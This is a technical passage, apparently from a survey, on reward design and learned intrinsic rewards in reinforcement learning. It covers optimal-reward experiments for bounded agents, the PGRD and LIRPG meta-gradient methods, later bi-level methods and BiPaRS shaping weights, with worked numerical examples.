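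For an unbounded agent, no reward works better than R. If the designer could build any rule that maps histories to actions, the agent, given R, would already follow the rule with the highest expected U. Being unbounded is a strong condition because it also requires the agent to learn as efficiently as its prior knowledge allows. A Q-learner that would eventually find the optimal policy but runs for only 10,000 steps is bounded.

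In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite a similar argument about evolution by Samuelson and Swinkels. A creature that fully understood how the world works would do best if it cared only about its expected number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

### Searching thousands of rewards

Singh and colleagues modeled the reward designer on evolution and treated an animal's fitness as the task reward. In their 2009 experiments, a Q-learning agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only when it ate, but it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty,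 and averaged the results over different placements of the food and water.

The best of these rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little. The search could also shift the food-based rewards by a constant, so the comparison was fair to them. Rewards of zero for hunger and a positive number for eating did very badly, presumably because they did not make the agent's initial estimates optimistic, an effect that Müller and Kudenko later studied for potentials.

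In another experiment, food appeared inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box while hungry than for other hungry states, so the agent spent that time learning where the boxes were and how to open them. It then ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared, while an agent rewarded only for food still had to learn. A potential that favoured open boxes would probably not have helped for long, because 10,000 steps without food would largely have overwritten its effect.

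The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg gave a Q-learner a choice between eating worms, worth 0.04 each, and carrying them uneaten across a grid to catch fish, worth 1 each. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifespans of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent had too little time to benefit from learning to fish. For lifespans of 26,000 steps or more, it heavily penalised eating worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. An agent given the task reward, shifted by the best constant for each lifespan, became a fisher only when its lifespan reached about 40,000 steps.

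The most extreme result came from a foraging task with a planning agent. The world was a 3 by 3 grid whose three rows were dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see the worm only when both were in the same cell. It learned a model of its world and planned to any depth, but the model treated the current observation as the whole state, so the agent could not keep track of which corridors it had just checked.

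Singh and colleagues searched over weighted sums of a reward for eating and a recency bonus,

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Over lives of 10,000 steps, an agent with the task reward ate 1.1 worms on average, and an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The agent with the best reward ate 408.7. That reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. With the task reward alone, the agent kept returning to places where its model wrongly predicted food.

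No fixed potential over this agent's observations could have helped. The agent finds the exact optimum within its own model, and the shaping terms telescope in a wrong model just as they do in the real world. The shaped agent would therefore choose among the same best actions at every step and still eat about one worm per lifetime. Unlike the count bonuses that come with guarantees, the useful bonus never fades, because the worm keeps moving and an agent that can't remember where it has looked must keep exploring.

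### Matching the reward to the limitation

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limitations to find out when a reward other than the task reward helps. They first made the worm visible and limited how far ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. In the worst position, the agent needed to look 8 steps ahead to see any reward. They searched for the best mix of eating and recency rewards at each planning depth, then measured the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

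At planning depth 0 the agent acted at random whatever its reward, and at depths 8 and 9 the task reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, agents with designed rewards ate more worms than agents with the task reward, sometimes as many as task-reward agents that planned two steps further ahead. The benefit disappeared where the theory predicts it should, which supports the argument from boundedness better than a single success would.

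Two more tests used agents with a flawed model. In one, the agent's shortest route passed through a dark room of two cells, and its location sensor gave the same reading in both. In the other, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, but the model did not include any effect of the worm's position on movement. The candidate rewards combined eating, a small count bonus and a term for the model's recent errors. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step in these two tests and in the earlier task where the worm was hidden.

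| Task | Random actions | Task reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.000009 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for the hidden-worm task remembers which corridors it has checked. The reference agents for the other two tasks follow the best route that avoids the dark room or the fan. With the task reward, the agent in the dark-room task kept entering the room and coming back out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

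The best reward for the dark room had a weight of −0.963 on model errors, so the agent avoids what it cannot predict, the opposite of curiosity. The error term averages errors in both directions, so bad luck roughly cancels out and mainly systematic mistakes remain. The reward also includes a count bonus because a new agent's model is wrong everywhere, and without encouragement to explore, the agent might never improve it. This reward probably changes the optimal policy, since Sorg expects that an agent with a proper memory would go through the dark room. But it raised the task reward earned by the designer's actual agent more than sixfold.

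The last test was Acrobot, a standard problem in which the agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The task reward was −1 per step, and the learner approximated its Q-values on grids of varying coarseness. A reward of roughly −0.1 plus the height of the tip worked better than the task reward on every grid except the coarsest. Improving the reward often helped more than refining the grid.

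### What a potential can do for a short-sighted planner

A planner that looks d steps ahead adds up the rewards along each possible path and ignores everything beyond. With potential-based shaping, the shaping rewards on a path from s₀ to s_d telescope as before, so the path's total is

Σ γᵗRₜ + γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to d − 1. Every path starts at s₀, so the last term does not affect the planner's choice. What remains is γᵈΦ(s_d), an estimate of what the final state is worth. Chess programs have long used such estimates at the leaves, the positions where their search stops. Sorg's thesis proves that for planners of this kind a potential and a leaf value are interchangeable.

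Suppose the charging robot is 10 steps from its charger, which is worth 1, and plans 3 steps ahead with γ = 0.9. Under the task reward every plan is worth 0, so the robot wanders. With V* as the potential, three steps towards the charger are worth 0.729 × 0.531 = 0.387 and three steps away are worth 0.729 × 0.282 = 0.206, leaving out the constant Φ(s₀). If the robot's model is accurate and it considers every path, evaluating the leaves with V* makes it act optimally at any planning depth, so no other reward can improve on this potential. But the designer has to know V*, whereas the recency bonus in the foraging task did not require knowing where the worms were.

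A potential adds the same amount to any two paths that begin and end in the same states, so it cannot distinguish a path along the edge of a pit from one across open floor. A general reward can penalise the steps near the pit. Sorg uses this difference to prove that general rewards can express preferences between paths that no leaf value can express.

This matters for planners that make errors before they reach the leaves. Sparse Sampling, for example, estimates each action's value from a few randomly sampled outcomes and then takes the highest estimate. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate averages 0.5. The planner therefore overestimates the value, and the error builds up over successive steps. UCT, a planner widely used in games, averages the results of simulated runs, and the many bad moves in early runs lower its estimates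 of good positions.

Sorg tested two planners, Sparse Sampling and UCT, on 5 by 5 mazes with eight pits that sent the agent back to the start. The same gradient-based algorithm was used to learn both potentials and general rewards. With Sparse Sampling and two samples per action, the general rewards did better than the potentials at every depth and came close to optimal behaviour. Potentials became less useful as the planner looked further ahead. Even with the exact V* at the leaves, planning one step ahead worked better than planning three. UCT showed the same pattern in mazes without random slips. At a depth of 5, a learned potential also did better than V*, so approximating V*, as Ng and colleagues advise, does not always give the best potential for a bounded planner.

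The general rewards in the mazes had a separate entry for every transition, so some of their advantage might have come from having more parameters. Sorg's experiment with the board game Othello removed this difference. Both kinds of reward used the same 64 features, one for each square, and differed only in whether they subtracted the previous position's score. Each UCT agent played against a fixed opponent that planned equally far ahead using the task reward.

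When the agents looked 2 moves ahead, the general reward had no advantage. At 16 moves it clearly beat every potential, and at 32 it did about as well as the best potential found during training. Sorg suggests that 2-move paths give few chances for errors along the way, while at 32 moves neither method could make up for the planner running only 100 simulations. The 16-move result shows that potentials can be the wrong choice even for a planner in a large game, but the general reward's advantage evidently depends on the planner's settings.

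### A reward made to measure

A reward chosen for its results with one agent in one environment may fail elsewhere. In the worm-and-fish experiment, extending the agent's life by just 1,000 steps reversed the best reward. The reversal came at a longer lifetime when the agent took more random actions, because these made it harder to carry a worm without eating it.

Without limits on what it can depend on, a reward can encode an entire policy, for instance by giving 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other. Finding the best reward is then as hard as finding the best policy. Singh and colleagues avoid this by searching over a range of environments and limiting what the reward can depend on. In their grid experiments, the reward could not depend on the agent's location, so it could not specify a route to the food. The rewards they found encouraged behavior that was useful in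 every environment, such as opening boxes, and each agent had to learn where its own boxes were.

Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards between the dark room and the fan world. The agent earned 0.0896 in the dark room with the reward tuned for the fan, and 0.0782 in the fan world with the reward tuned for the dark room. With a rounded version of the reward, which had weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, it earned 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 in the fan world. The precise weights therefore mattered little here, but the two worlds were similar and the agent was the same in both. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

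Keeping the same reward is riskier when the agent improves than when it moves to a new environment. An agent given the reward designed for a 25,000-step life would keep eating worms for 0.04 each even if it lived for 50,000 steps. The Acrobot reward is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, and the run ends at 0.5, so an agent skilled enough to hold the tip between these heights could earn reward indefinitely without finishing. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example, and the Acrobot learner may have avoided it only because it couldn't hold the tip there.

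Some designed rewards should adapt when the agent changes. If the agent in the dark room gained a sensor that let it distinguish the two cells, its model errors there would shrink, and so would the penalty for entering. A reward that measures an agent's limitation directly is therefore safer than one that only compensates for it. In general, though, the designer has to repeat the search whenever the agent changes. Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't refer to the agent, so it still holds after any upgrade.

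The search also takes a lot of computation, since testing 54,000 rewards over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each requires more than 100 billion steps, even before trying different learning rates. A designer with that much computing power could perhaps have built a less bounded agent instead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis call such exhaustive searches inefficient and replace them with a gradient method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Evolution spreads the computation over many generations, and *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates this without a central search. Its agents inherit a reward function from their parent and learn from it during their lives. Births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy, which should favour rewards that make the population grow.

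*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) made precise the objection that finding a better reward takes computation. Weak mitigation means that a better reward than R exists for an agent, however hard it is to find. Strong mitigation requires that, with the same fixed amount of computation, an agent that uses part of it to find a reward earns more under R than one that uses all of it to pursue R.

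Their agent has a critic, which chooses the reward and learns from the task reward, and an actor, which plans with the chosen reward. If there are only a few candidate rewards, the critic can treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and try each candidate for long stretches. Bratman and colleagues show that, with high probability, such an agent comes within ε of the task reward it would have earned by using the best candidate from the start. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in several quantities, including how long the agent's average task reward takes to settle under a given candidate. In small mazes and in Othello, agents that divided their effort between choosing rewards and planning earned more than agents that only planned, with the same limit on computing time per decision.

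## Learning the reward by gradient ascent

Singh and colleagues found good rewards by testing thousands of candidates, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of reward parameters grows. Gradient methods start with one reward and adjust it while the agent runs, using the derivative of the agent's task return with respect to the reward parameters η. These parameters affect the task return only through the agent's behaviour, so the derivative has to pass through whatever procedure turns rewards into behaviour. That procedure is the planner in a planning agent and the learning update in a learning agent, where researchers call the derivative a meta-gradient. Both are cases of bi-level optimisation, in which an inner process optimises behaviour for the learned reward and an outer one adjusts that reward to raise the task return.

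### Rewards as policy parameters

The method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* is called PGRD, short for policy gradient for reward design. Sorg and colleagues apply it to an agent that plans d steps ahead with a model T of its environment:

Q_d(s, a) = R_η(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s', a')

where R_η is the learned reward and Q₀ = R_η. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(kQ_d), where a larger k makes it more likely to take the action with the highest value. Since the planner is fixed, η determines these probabilities completely. The reward parameters are therefore policy parameters in an unusual form, and standard policy-gradient methods can train them. At depth 0 the agent acts on the reward alone, and PGRD becomes an older policy-gradient algorithm called OLPOMDP.

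The derivative has two parts. The first is the effect of the action probabilities on the task return, which policy-gradient methods already estimate. The second is the effect of η on those probabilities, which requires differentiating the plan:

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R_η(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s', a*)

where a* is the planner's best action in s'. This recursion has the same form as the planning equation, so the agent can compute both together. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative for each weight is the discounted amount of that feature the agent expects to collect along its plan.

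In the two-state example, let η be the bonus for stepping from A to B, currently 0.5, and let the agent plan without a depth limit. An agent that turns back at B plans to loop forever, so each unit of bonus raises the value of turning back by 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74 without changing the value of finishing. Raising the bonus would therefore make turning back more likely and lower the task return, so PGRD lowers the bonus.

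The agent needs some randomness, since otherwise the gradient at a bonus of 0.5 is zero. With k = 2, the agent finishes from B 6% of the time at a bonus of 0.5 and 14% of the time at 0.4. Its task return rises from 0.23 to 0.42, so the outer learner has a usable gradient. With k = 100, the value in Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the chance of finishing at a bonus of 0.5 is below 10⁻⁵⁹, so the gradient is nonzero but far too small to use.

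Sorg and colleagues proved that η converges to a stable equilibrium, which is typically a local optimum of the task return. The theorem assumes a fixed model, suitably shrinking step sizes and a small term that pulls η towards zero. It also assumes that the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, which excludes tasks with several places where it could get permanently stuck. The theorem does not guarantee the best reward, or even one better than the starting reward, because early noisy steps may carry η towards a worse optimum. It also sets no limit on how long convergence takes. An exhaustive search, by contrast, returns the best of its candidates if it measures their performance accurately.

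### Planning depth and wrong models

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the foraging world. In the first experiment, the agent could always see the worm and learned its model as it acted. PGRD started from the task reward, and the researchers tuned its step size and one other setting for each planning depth from 0 to 6. At depth 6, the worm was always within range, so changing the reward did not help. At every smaller depth, agents that adapted their reward ate significantly more worms than agents that kept the task reward. Deeper planning helped both groups.

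When the reward had a separate entry for every observation and action, agents at all depths approached the best possible performance. A compact reward, based mainly on recency bonuses, worked faster at depths 3 to 5 but never reached the optimum at smaller depths.

In the second experiment, the agent planned with a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. A reward with enough entries can cancel such errors. Suppose the agent would behave well if it scored its actions by some function C(s, a). The outer learner can then set

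R_η(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) max C(s', a')

and a planner with no depth limit adds back exactly what the second term subtracts, however wrong T is. In the experiment, agents at every depth eventually reached the optimum, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent at depth 0, which ignored the model, learned fastest. Here the learned reward simply encodes a policy, and the planner gets in the way.

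Planning was more useful when the agent could see the worm only if both were in the same cell. With the task reward, planning agents again did worse than agents that did not plan. Adapting the compact reward improved results at every planning depth, though only slightly at depth 0.

Finally, Sorg and colleagues ran tests on Acrobot, a two-part arm, with agents that had a perfect model of it. Each success earned a task reward of 1, and the arm then returned to its resting position. The learned reward depended on the joint angles, their speeds and the height of the tip. Adapting this reward helped at both planning depths shown, 0 and 6, and the agent that both adapted its reward and planned six steps ahead did best.

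### Differentiating through a learning step

PGRD trains a reward for a planner that has a model and does not otherwise learn a policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. Its method, LIRPG, uses one network for the policy, with parameters θ, and another for an intrinsic reward F_η(s, a). The agent maximises R + λF_η, where λ is a fixed weight, while the outer learner changes η to raise the task reward R alone.

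First, the agent plays an episode and updates its policy:

θ' = θ + αG ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here α is the step size and the return G is the discounted sum of R + λF_η from that time step onwards. The update makes an action more likely if a high return followed it.

Next, the outer learner needs the effect of η on J(θ'), the expected task return of the updated policy. By the chain rule,

∇_η J(θ') = ∇_η θ' · ∇_θ' J(θ')

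LIRPG treats the old parameters θ as constants, and the task reward does not depend on η, so only the intrinsic part of G contributes to the first factor:

∇_η θ' = αλ [Σ γ^{i−t} ∇_η F_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs from step t to the end of the episode. The second factor is an ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, evaluated at the new policy.

Estimating that second factor would normally require another episode, played with the new policy. LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the change in the action's probability:

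∇_θ' J(θ') ≈ G_R ∇_θ' π_θ'(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)

where G_R is the task return from that step. This is importance sampling: if the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, each recorded instance counts double. The correction is only partial, because the recorded states and later rewards still come from the old policy. The outer learner multiplies the two factors, takes a small step in η, and the cycle starts again.

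A doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), derives a simpler form of the meta-gradient for a tabular policy and a one-step reward calculation. The outer learner raises the reward for actions with a positive task advantage, those whose expected task return is above the policy's average in that state, and lowers it for actions with a negative advantage. Frequently taken actions have more influence on the update.

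This form makes LIRPG easier to compare with potential-based shaping. If the potential is the current policy's value function, the task reward plus the shaping equals the advantage on average. If F were exactly c times the advantages of one fixed policy, for some positive c, its expected total would be c times the expected task return minus a constant, so the optimal policies would stay the same. LIRPG has no such guarantee, because η accumulates advantages from a changing policy, with unequal weights, in a network that can only approximate them.

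### One update in numbers

Consider a task with a single decision, in which the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The policy has one parameter, a logit x, and takes the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It starts at x = 0, where both actions are equally likely. Let the step size and λ both be 1, and let η be a bonus for the first action.

The expected shaped reward is p(1 + η). Its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p)(1 + η), which is 0.25(1 + η) at p = 0.5, so the average update gives

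x' = 0.25(1 + η)

Without a bonus, x' is 0.25 and the probability of the first action rises to 0.562. The meta-gradient is the effect of η on x' multiplied by the effect of x' on the task return:

0.25 × (0.562 × 0.438) = 0.06

The outer learner therefore raises η, and would do so from any starting value, because a larger bonus always moves the policy further towards the better action. At η = 1, the new logit is 0.5 and the probability is 0.622. Doubling the step size without a bonus would have given the same result.

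In this task, the bonus only increases the learning rate. The bonus keeps growing as the policy improves, but more slowly. When the first action has a probability of 0.95 and η is 0, the meta-gradient is only about 0.002. The growth is harmless here because the bonus favours the right action, but the size of a learned reward need not reflect what an action is worth. In practice, LIRPG's networks limit each intrinsic reward to between −1 and 1, and optimisers that rescale their updates weaken the effect on the learning rate.

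A learned reward can also give the agent earlier feedback, which a larger learning rate cannot do. If an action leads to a task reward 20 steps later, F can reward the action immediately, so the agent no longer has to work out which of the last 20 actions deserves the credit.

### Fifteen games and five simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to the learning algorithm A2C on 15 Atari games. They chose games that A2C could play well but did not learn too quickly, which left room for improvement. Over five runs of 50 million steps per game, the agents with learned rewards scored higher than plain A2C on all 15. On nine games, the improvement exceeded 10% on a scale normalised by human scores.

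On every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, LIRPG did better than a simple alternative, a constant bonus for every step the agent stayed alive. The learned reward for the same action usually varied from state to state, so it was more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

However, Zheng and colleagues tuned LIRPG more than its baselines. For each game, they tried six values of λ and four of another setting, then reported the best results. They left plain A2C at its default settings and tuned the survival bonus on only two games. The best of up to 24 noisy averages would probably beat a single baseline even if the learned reward had no effect. Part of the gain may also have come from a larger effective learning rate, which the experiment did not test separately. The scores therefore show that LIRPG can work with large networks, but probably overstate how much it helps.

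The second experiment used PPO and five simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. To make learning harder, Zheng and colleagues withheld the task reward and delivered the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. This time they did not tune LIRPG for each body. In the main results, with a delay of 20 steps and ten runs per task, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO for four of the five bodies but made performance worse on Ant. They did not identify the cause, though they suggested that tuning for each task might improve the results.

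They also trained the policy on the learned reward alone, using the task reward only to train η. The policy performed about as well as it did with the combined reward on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward therefore contained enough task information to teach complex movement, which a survival bonus could not have done. Strictly, this is reward replacement, not shaping. If the outer learner makes a mistake, nothing in the agent's own objective keeps it working on the task.

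### When the data contain no task reward

The second factor of LIRPG's meta-gradient contains the task return G_R. If the agent has never received any task reward, G_R is zero throughout its data, so the meta-gradient is zero too. In the two-action example, if neither action has produced any task reward yet, the outer update cannot favor one bonus over another. The delayed rewards in the MuJoCo experiments did not cause this problem, because the agents still received a reward every few dozen steps. It does arise in games with very rare rewards, like *Montezuma's Revenge*.

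*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes this precise for a simplified learner on a chain of states. The agent starts in the middle, and the only reward is at the right-hand end. The theorem gives the number of steps needed to learn the optimal policy, with or without a learned reward and a count bonus. For 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the numbers are:

| Extra reward | Steps to learn the optimal policy |
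|---|---|
| None | at least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward only | at least 524,288 on average |
| Count bonus only | 1,240 |
| Both | at most 62 |

An agent with only a learned reward has the same bound as an agent with no help. Once a count bonus has brought the agent to the goal, the learned reward greatly reduces the remaining work.

The thesis turns this into a method called ExploRS, which adds a learned reward and a bonus of roughly λ/√n to the task reward. Its simplified meta-gradient needs only recorded episodes, so it also works with Q-learning, whereas LIRPG requires a policy-gradient agent. In tests on a chain, a set of rooms and a task with keys, ExploRS performed better than the learned reward or the bonus alone.

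The tests also included distractor states, which gave a reward of 0.01, while the goal gave much more. An agent that finds a distractor first learns from the wrong task reward. In the task with keys, three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than no shaping when distractors were present. One was a version of LIRPG that computed meta-gradients differently from the original, so the result is only indirect evidence about LIRPG itself. The explanation, which applies to any method of this kind, is that the outer learner reinforces whatever has earned reward so far, and this can make a poor local optimum harder to leave.

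ExploRS reduces this risk but offers no general guarantee. Its count bonus fades, while the learned reward stays. According to the thesis, its environments were simple and the method's stability still needs analysis.

### Looking one update ahead

LIRPG also evaluates a reward by the task return right after one policy update, so a reward that makes the agent worse at first and better later scores poorly. In Sorg's choice between worms and fish, a single update towards eating worms increases the return at once, but one towards fishing adds almost nothing. The outer learner would tend to raise the reward for worms, even if the agent lives long enough to benefit from fishing.

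*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) analyses the same problem for learning rates. A learning rate chosen to reduce the loss most on the next step falls too quickly. The low rate suppresses noise in directions where the loss curves steeply, but makes little progress in flatter ones. Looking one step ahead is optimal if the updates have no noise or the loss curves equally in all directions, but neural network training usually meets neither condition. A learned reward can act partly as a learning rate, so it is probably subject to the same bias.

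Differentiating through a longer window of updates can reduce the bias, but it makes the estimate noisier. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) tested this on slot-machine tasks in which the outer learner tuned the inner learner's step size. Longer windows generally reduced the bias but greatly increased the variance. In a grid world where two objects regularly swapped rewards, the window's length largely determined which solution the outer learner reached.

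Even with a longer window, the meta-gradient needs to account for how rewards affect the data. If a bonus sends the charging robot into a new room, the next batch of experience includes that room, so later updates may improve. An exact meta-gradient over several updates has a separate term for this effect, which Vuorio and colleagues call the sampling correction. They list LIRPG among the methods that leave it out. LIRPG's importance sampling does not replace the sampling correction, because it only adjusts old data to fit a new policy.

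In the slot-machine experiments, the outer learner reached the right solution with the correction but moved away from a good one without it. The exact estimate, though, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the simplest one. In the grid world, the correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators they tested was good enough to train complex sets of parameters. Their tasks were small and did not involve learned rewards, but a reward network does have a complex set of parameters.

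### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, addressed the short horizon by evaluating each reward function over an agent's whole lifetime. Each lifetime consists of many episodes and begins with a new task and a randomly initialised policy. Only the reward function, a recurrent network, carries over between lifetimes. Its input is the agent's history in the current lifetime, including earlier episodes. The agent trains on this learned reward alone.

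The outer learner maximises the task reward summed over the agent's lifetime. Differentiating through thousands of policy updates is infeasible, so the method still truncates the derivative after a fixed number of updates. A second network estimates the task reward the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime, so an exploratory action can receive credit for rewards it makes possible many episodes later.

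In one test environment, objects A, B and C have values that are fixed within each life and drawn at random from the ranges −1 to 1, −0.5 to 0 and 0 to 0.5. An agent that knows only these ranges should choose C if it has a single episode, because C is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0. But an agent that has tried both can keep choosing the better one, which is worth about 0.40 on average. Trying A therefore loses 0.25 on average in one episode and gains about 0.15 in each later episode, so the total gain exceeds the loss after two later episodes. An objective based on a single episode includes the loss but leaves out the later gains.

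The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C, avoid B and then return to the better object. In another environment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there in later episodes. Count bonuses and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward had the effect designers want from a fading bonus, but nobody had to specify a schedule for it.

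In a third environment, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward became negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's policy more random and helped it adapt. No potential-based reward could give an agent an incentive to make that change if its policy was already optimal for the current episode. But the benefit depends on the regular schedule. If the swaps stopped, the agent would keep losing task reward by preparing for them.

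When Zheng and colleagues removed the learned reward's access to the lifetime history, it did much worse because it could no longer depend on what the agent had already discovered. Replacing the lifetime objective with an episodic one hurt performance in three of the four environments. These results support the explanation that the gains came from learning across episodes.

Learned rewards also transferred to agents whose movement controls had been swapped, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. This works because the rewards depend on what happens in the environment, not on which action the agent takes. Learned policies transferred poorly when the controls changed. With the original controls, however, RL², a recurrent policy trained across many lives, did better than the learned reward. It could act well from the first episode,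 while a new agent with a learned reward first had to learn how to move.

These experiments used small grid worlds, and the outer learner needed many complete lifetimes from the same family of tasks. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) notes that the effect of such learned rewards on tasks outside this family is unknown, and that what an outer learner has learned can sometimes hinder adaptation to new tasks.

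### From learned rewards to learned updates

Recent work uses the same chain rule to learn other parts of the training process. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learns the whole update rule, with a new agent in each lifetime. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows a later method of this kind, DiscoRL, on a smaller scale. Its agents lived for 100,000 to one million steps, and training used 224.8 million steps in total. DiscoRL needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best reported rule from Atari games. These methods do not learn a separate reward, but they show how many steps it can take to judge a learning process by its long-term results.

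*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a single coefficient in the policy update. It updates the policy on one batch of recorded data and evaluates the result on another. LIRPG uses the same episode for both steps, so a lucky episode can influence both the update and its evaluation.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) keeps a set of supplied intrinsic rewards fixed, instead of learning the reward as LIRPG does, and learns the policy from which training on those rewards should start. Its algorithm, IRPO, makes a copy of a base policy for each intrinsic reward and gives each copy several updates, five in the experiments. It then measures the copies' task returns and passes the gradients back through those updates to the base policy, with more weight on the most successful copies.

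A small example from the paper has two policy parameters. The task return is highest at (0, 0) and the intrinsic return at (0, −2). With five updates on the intrinsic reward and a step size of 0.1, the best starting point is about (0, 4.1). The base policy does badly there, but a copy that receives the five updates ends at the task's optimum. IRPO therefore returns the updated copy, not the base policy.

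This means the intrinsic reward can be useful even if its optimum differs from the task's. IRPO can find an optimal policy if some starting point leads to one within the fixed number of updates. Cho and Tran acknowledge that this is harder to ensure with few intrinsic rewards, but that adding more requires more data. They also prove that the ordinary policy gradient vanishes as task rewards become sparser. IRPO outperformed the methods they compared it with in several sparse-reward environments, but it still has no signal to pass back unless at least one copy finds some task reward.

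Other researchers study the bi-level problem itself. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where an outer learner chooses a reward whose optimal policy matches an expert's demonstrations. Several policies may be optimal for the same reward, so the problem may need a rule for choosing among them. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) adds a term to the inner objective that favours randomness in the policy. The best policy then changes smoothly with the reward parameters, instead of switching abruptly as it does at a bonus of 0.21 in the two-state example. This makes the gradient easier to analyse, but the policy is optimal for a slightly different objective.

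## Learning how far to trust a given shaping reward

LIRPG and similar methods learn a shaping reward from scratch. Designers usually have at least a rough idea for one, such as a bonus for approaching the goal, but they often cannot tell whether it will help the agent, make no difference or mislead it. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for cycling towards the goal looked sensible but misled the agent. Instead of learning a new reward, a learner can take the designer's shaping reward F and learn how much of it to use.

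Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply F by a learned weight z:

R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + z_η(s, a) F(s, a)

A weight of 1 leaves F as the designer wrote it, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. Their method, BiPaRS (pronounced "bypass"), chooses the weight parameters η by bi-level optimisation:

maximise J_R(π_η) over η, where π_η = arg max J_{R + zF}(π) over π

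J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π under the task reward alone, and J_{R + zF}(π) is its return under the shaped reward.

Setting the weight to 0 everywhere trivially solves this problem as literally stated, because the inner learner then finds the best policy for the task, and no shaping can improve on that. Shaping helps only because real learners stop short of the best policy, and the formula leaves this out. In the two-state example with a bonus of 0.5, an exact inner learner finishes at any weight below 0.42, so weights of 0 and 0.4 score the same under the formula, even if one makes learning much faster.

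### A weight for every state and action

The BiPaRS gradient theorem gives the effect of the weights on task return:

∇_η J_R = E[∇_η log π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)]

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits, and Q^π counts only the task reward. The outer learner therefore changes the weights to make actions with a high task value more likely. This is the ordinary policy gradient, except that the derivative is with respect to η instead of the policy's own parameters. That derivative is hard to compute because η affects the policy only through training. The theorem assumes that the derivative exists but does not provide a way to compute it.

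Hu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Explicit mapping feeds the weights for the current state into the policy network as an extra input, so the chain rule gives the derivative directly. This takes little computation, in proportion to the number of weight parameters m. But the network receives only one set of weights per state at any time, so its response to different weights may not match what it would learn by training with them.

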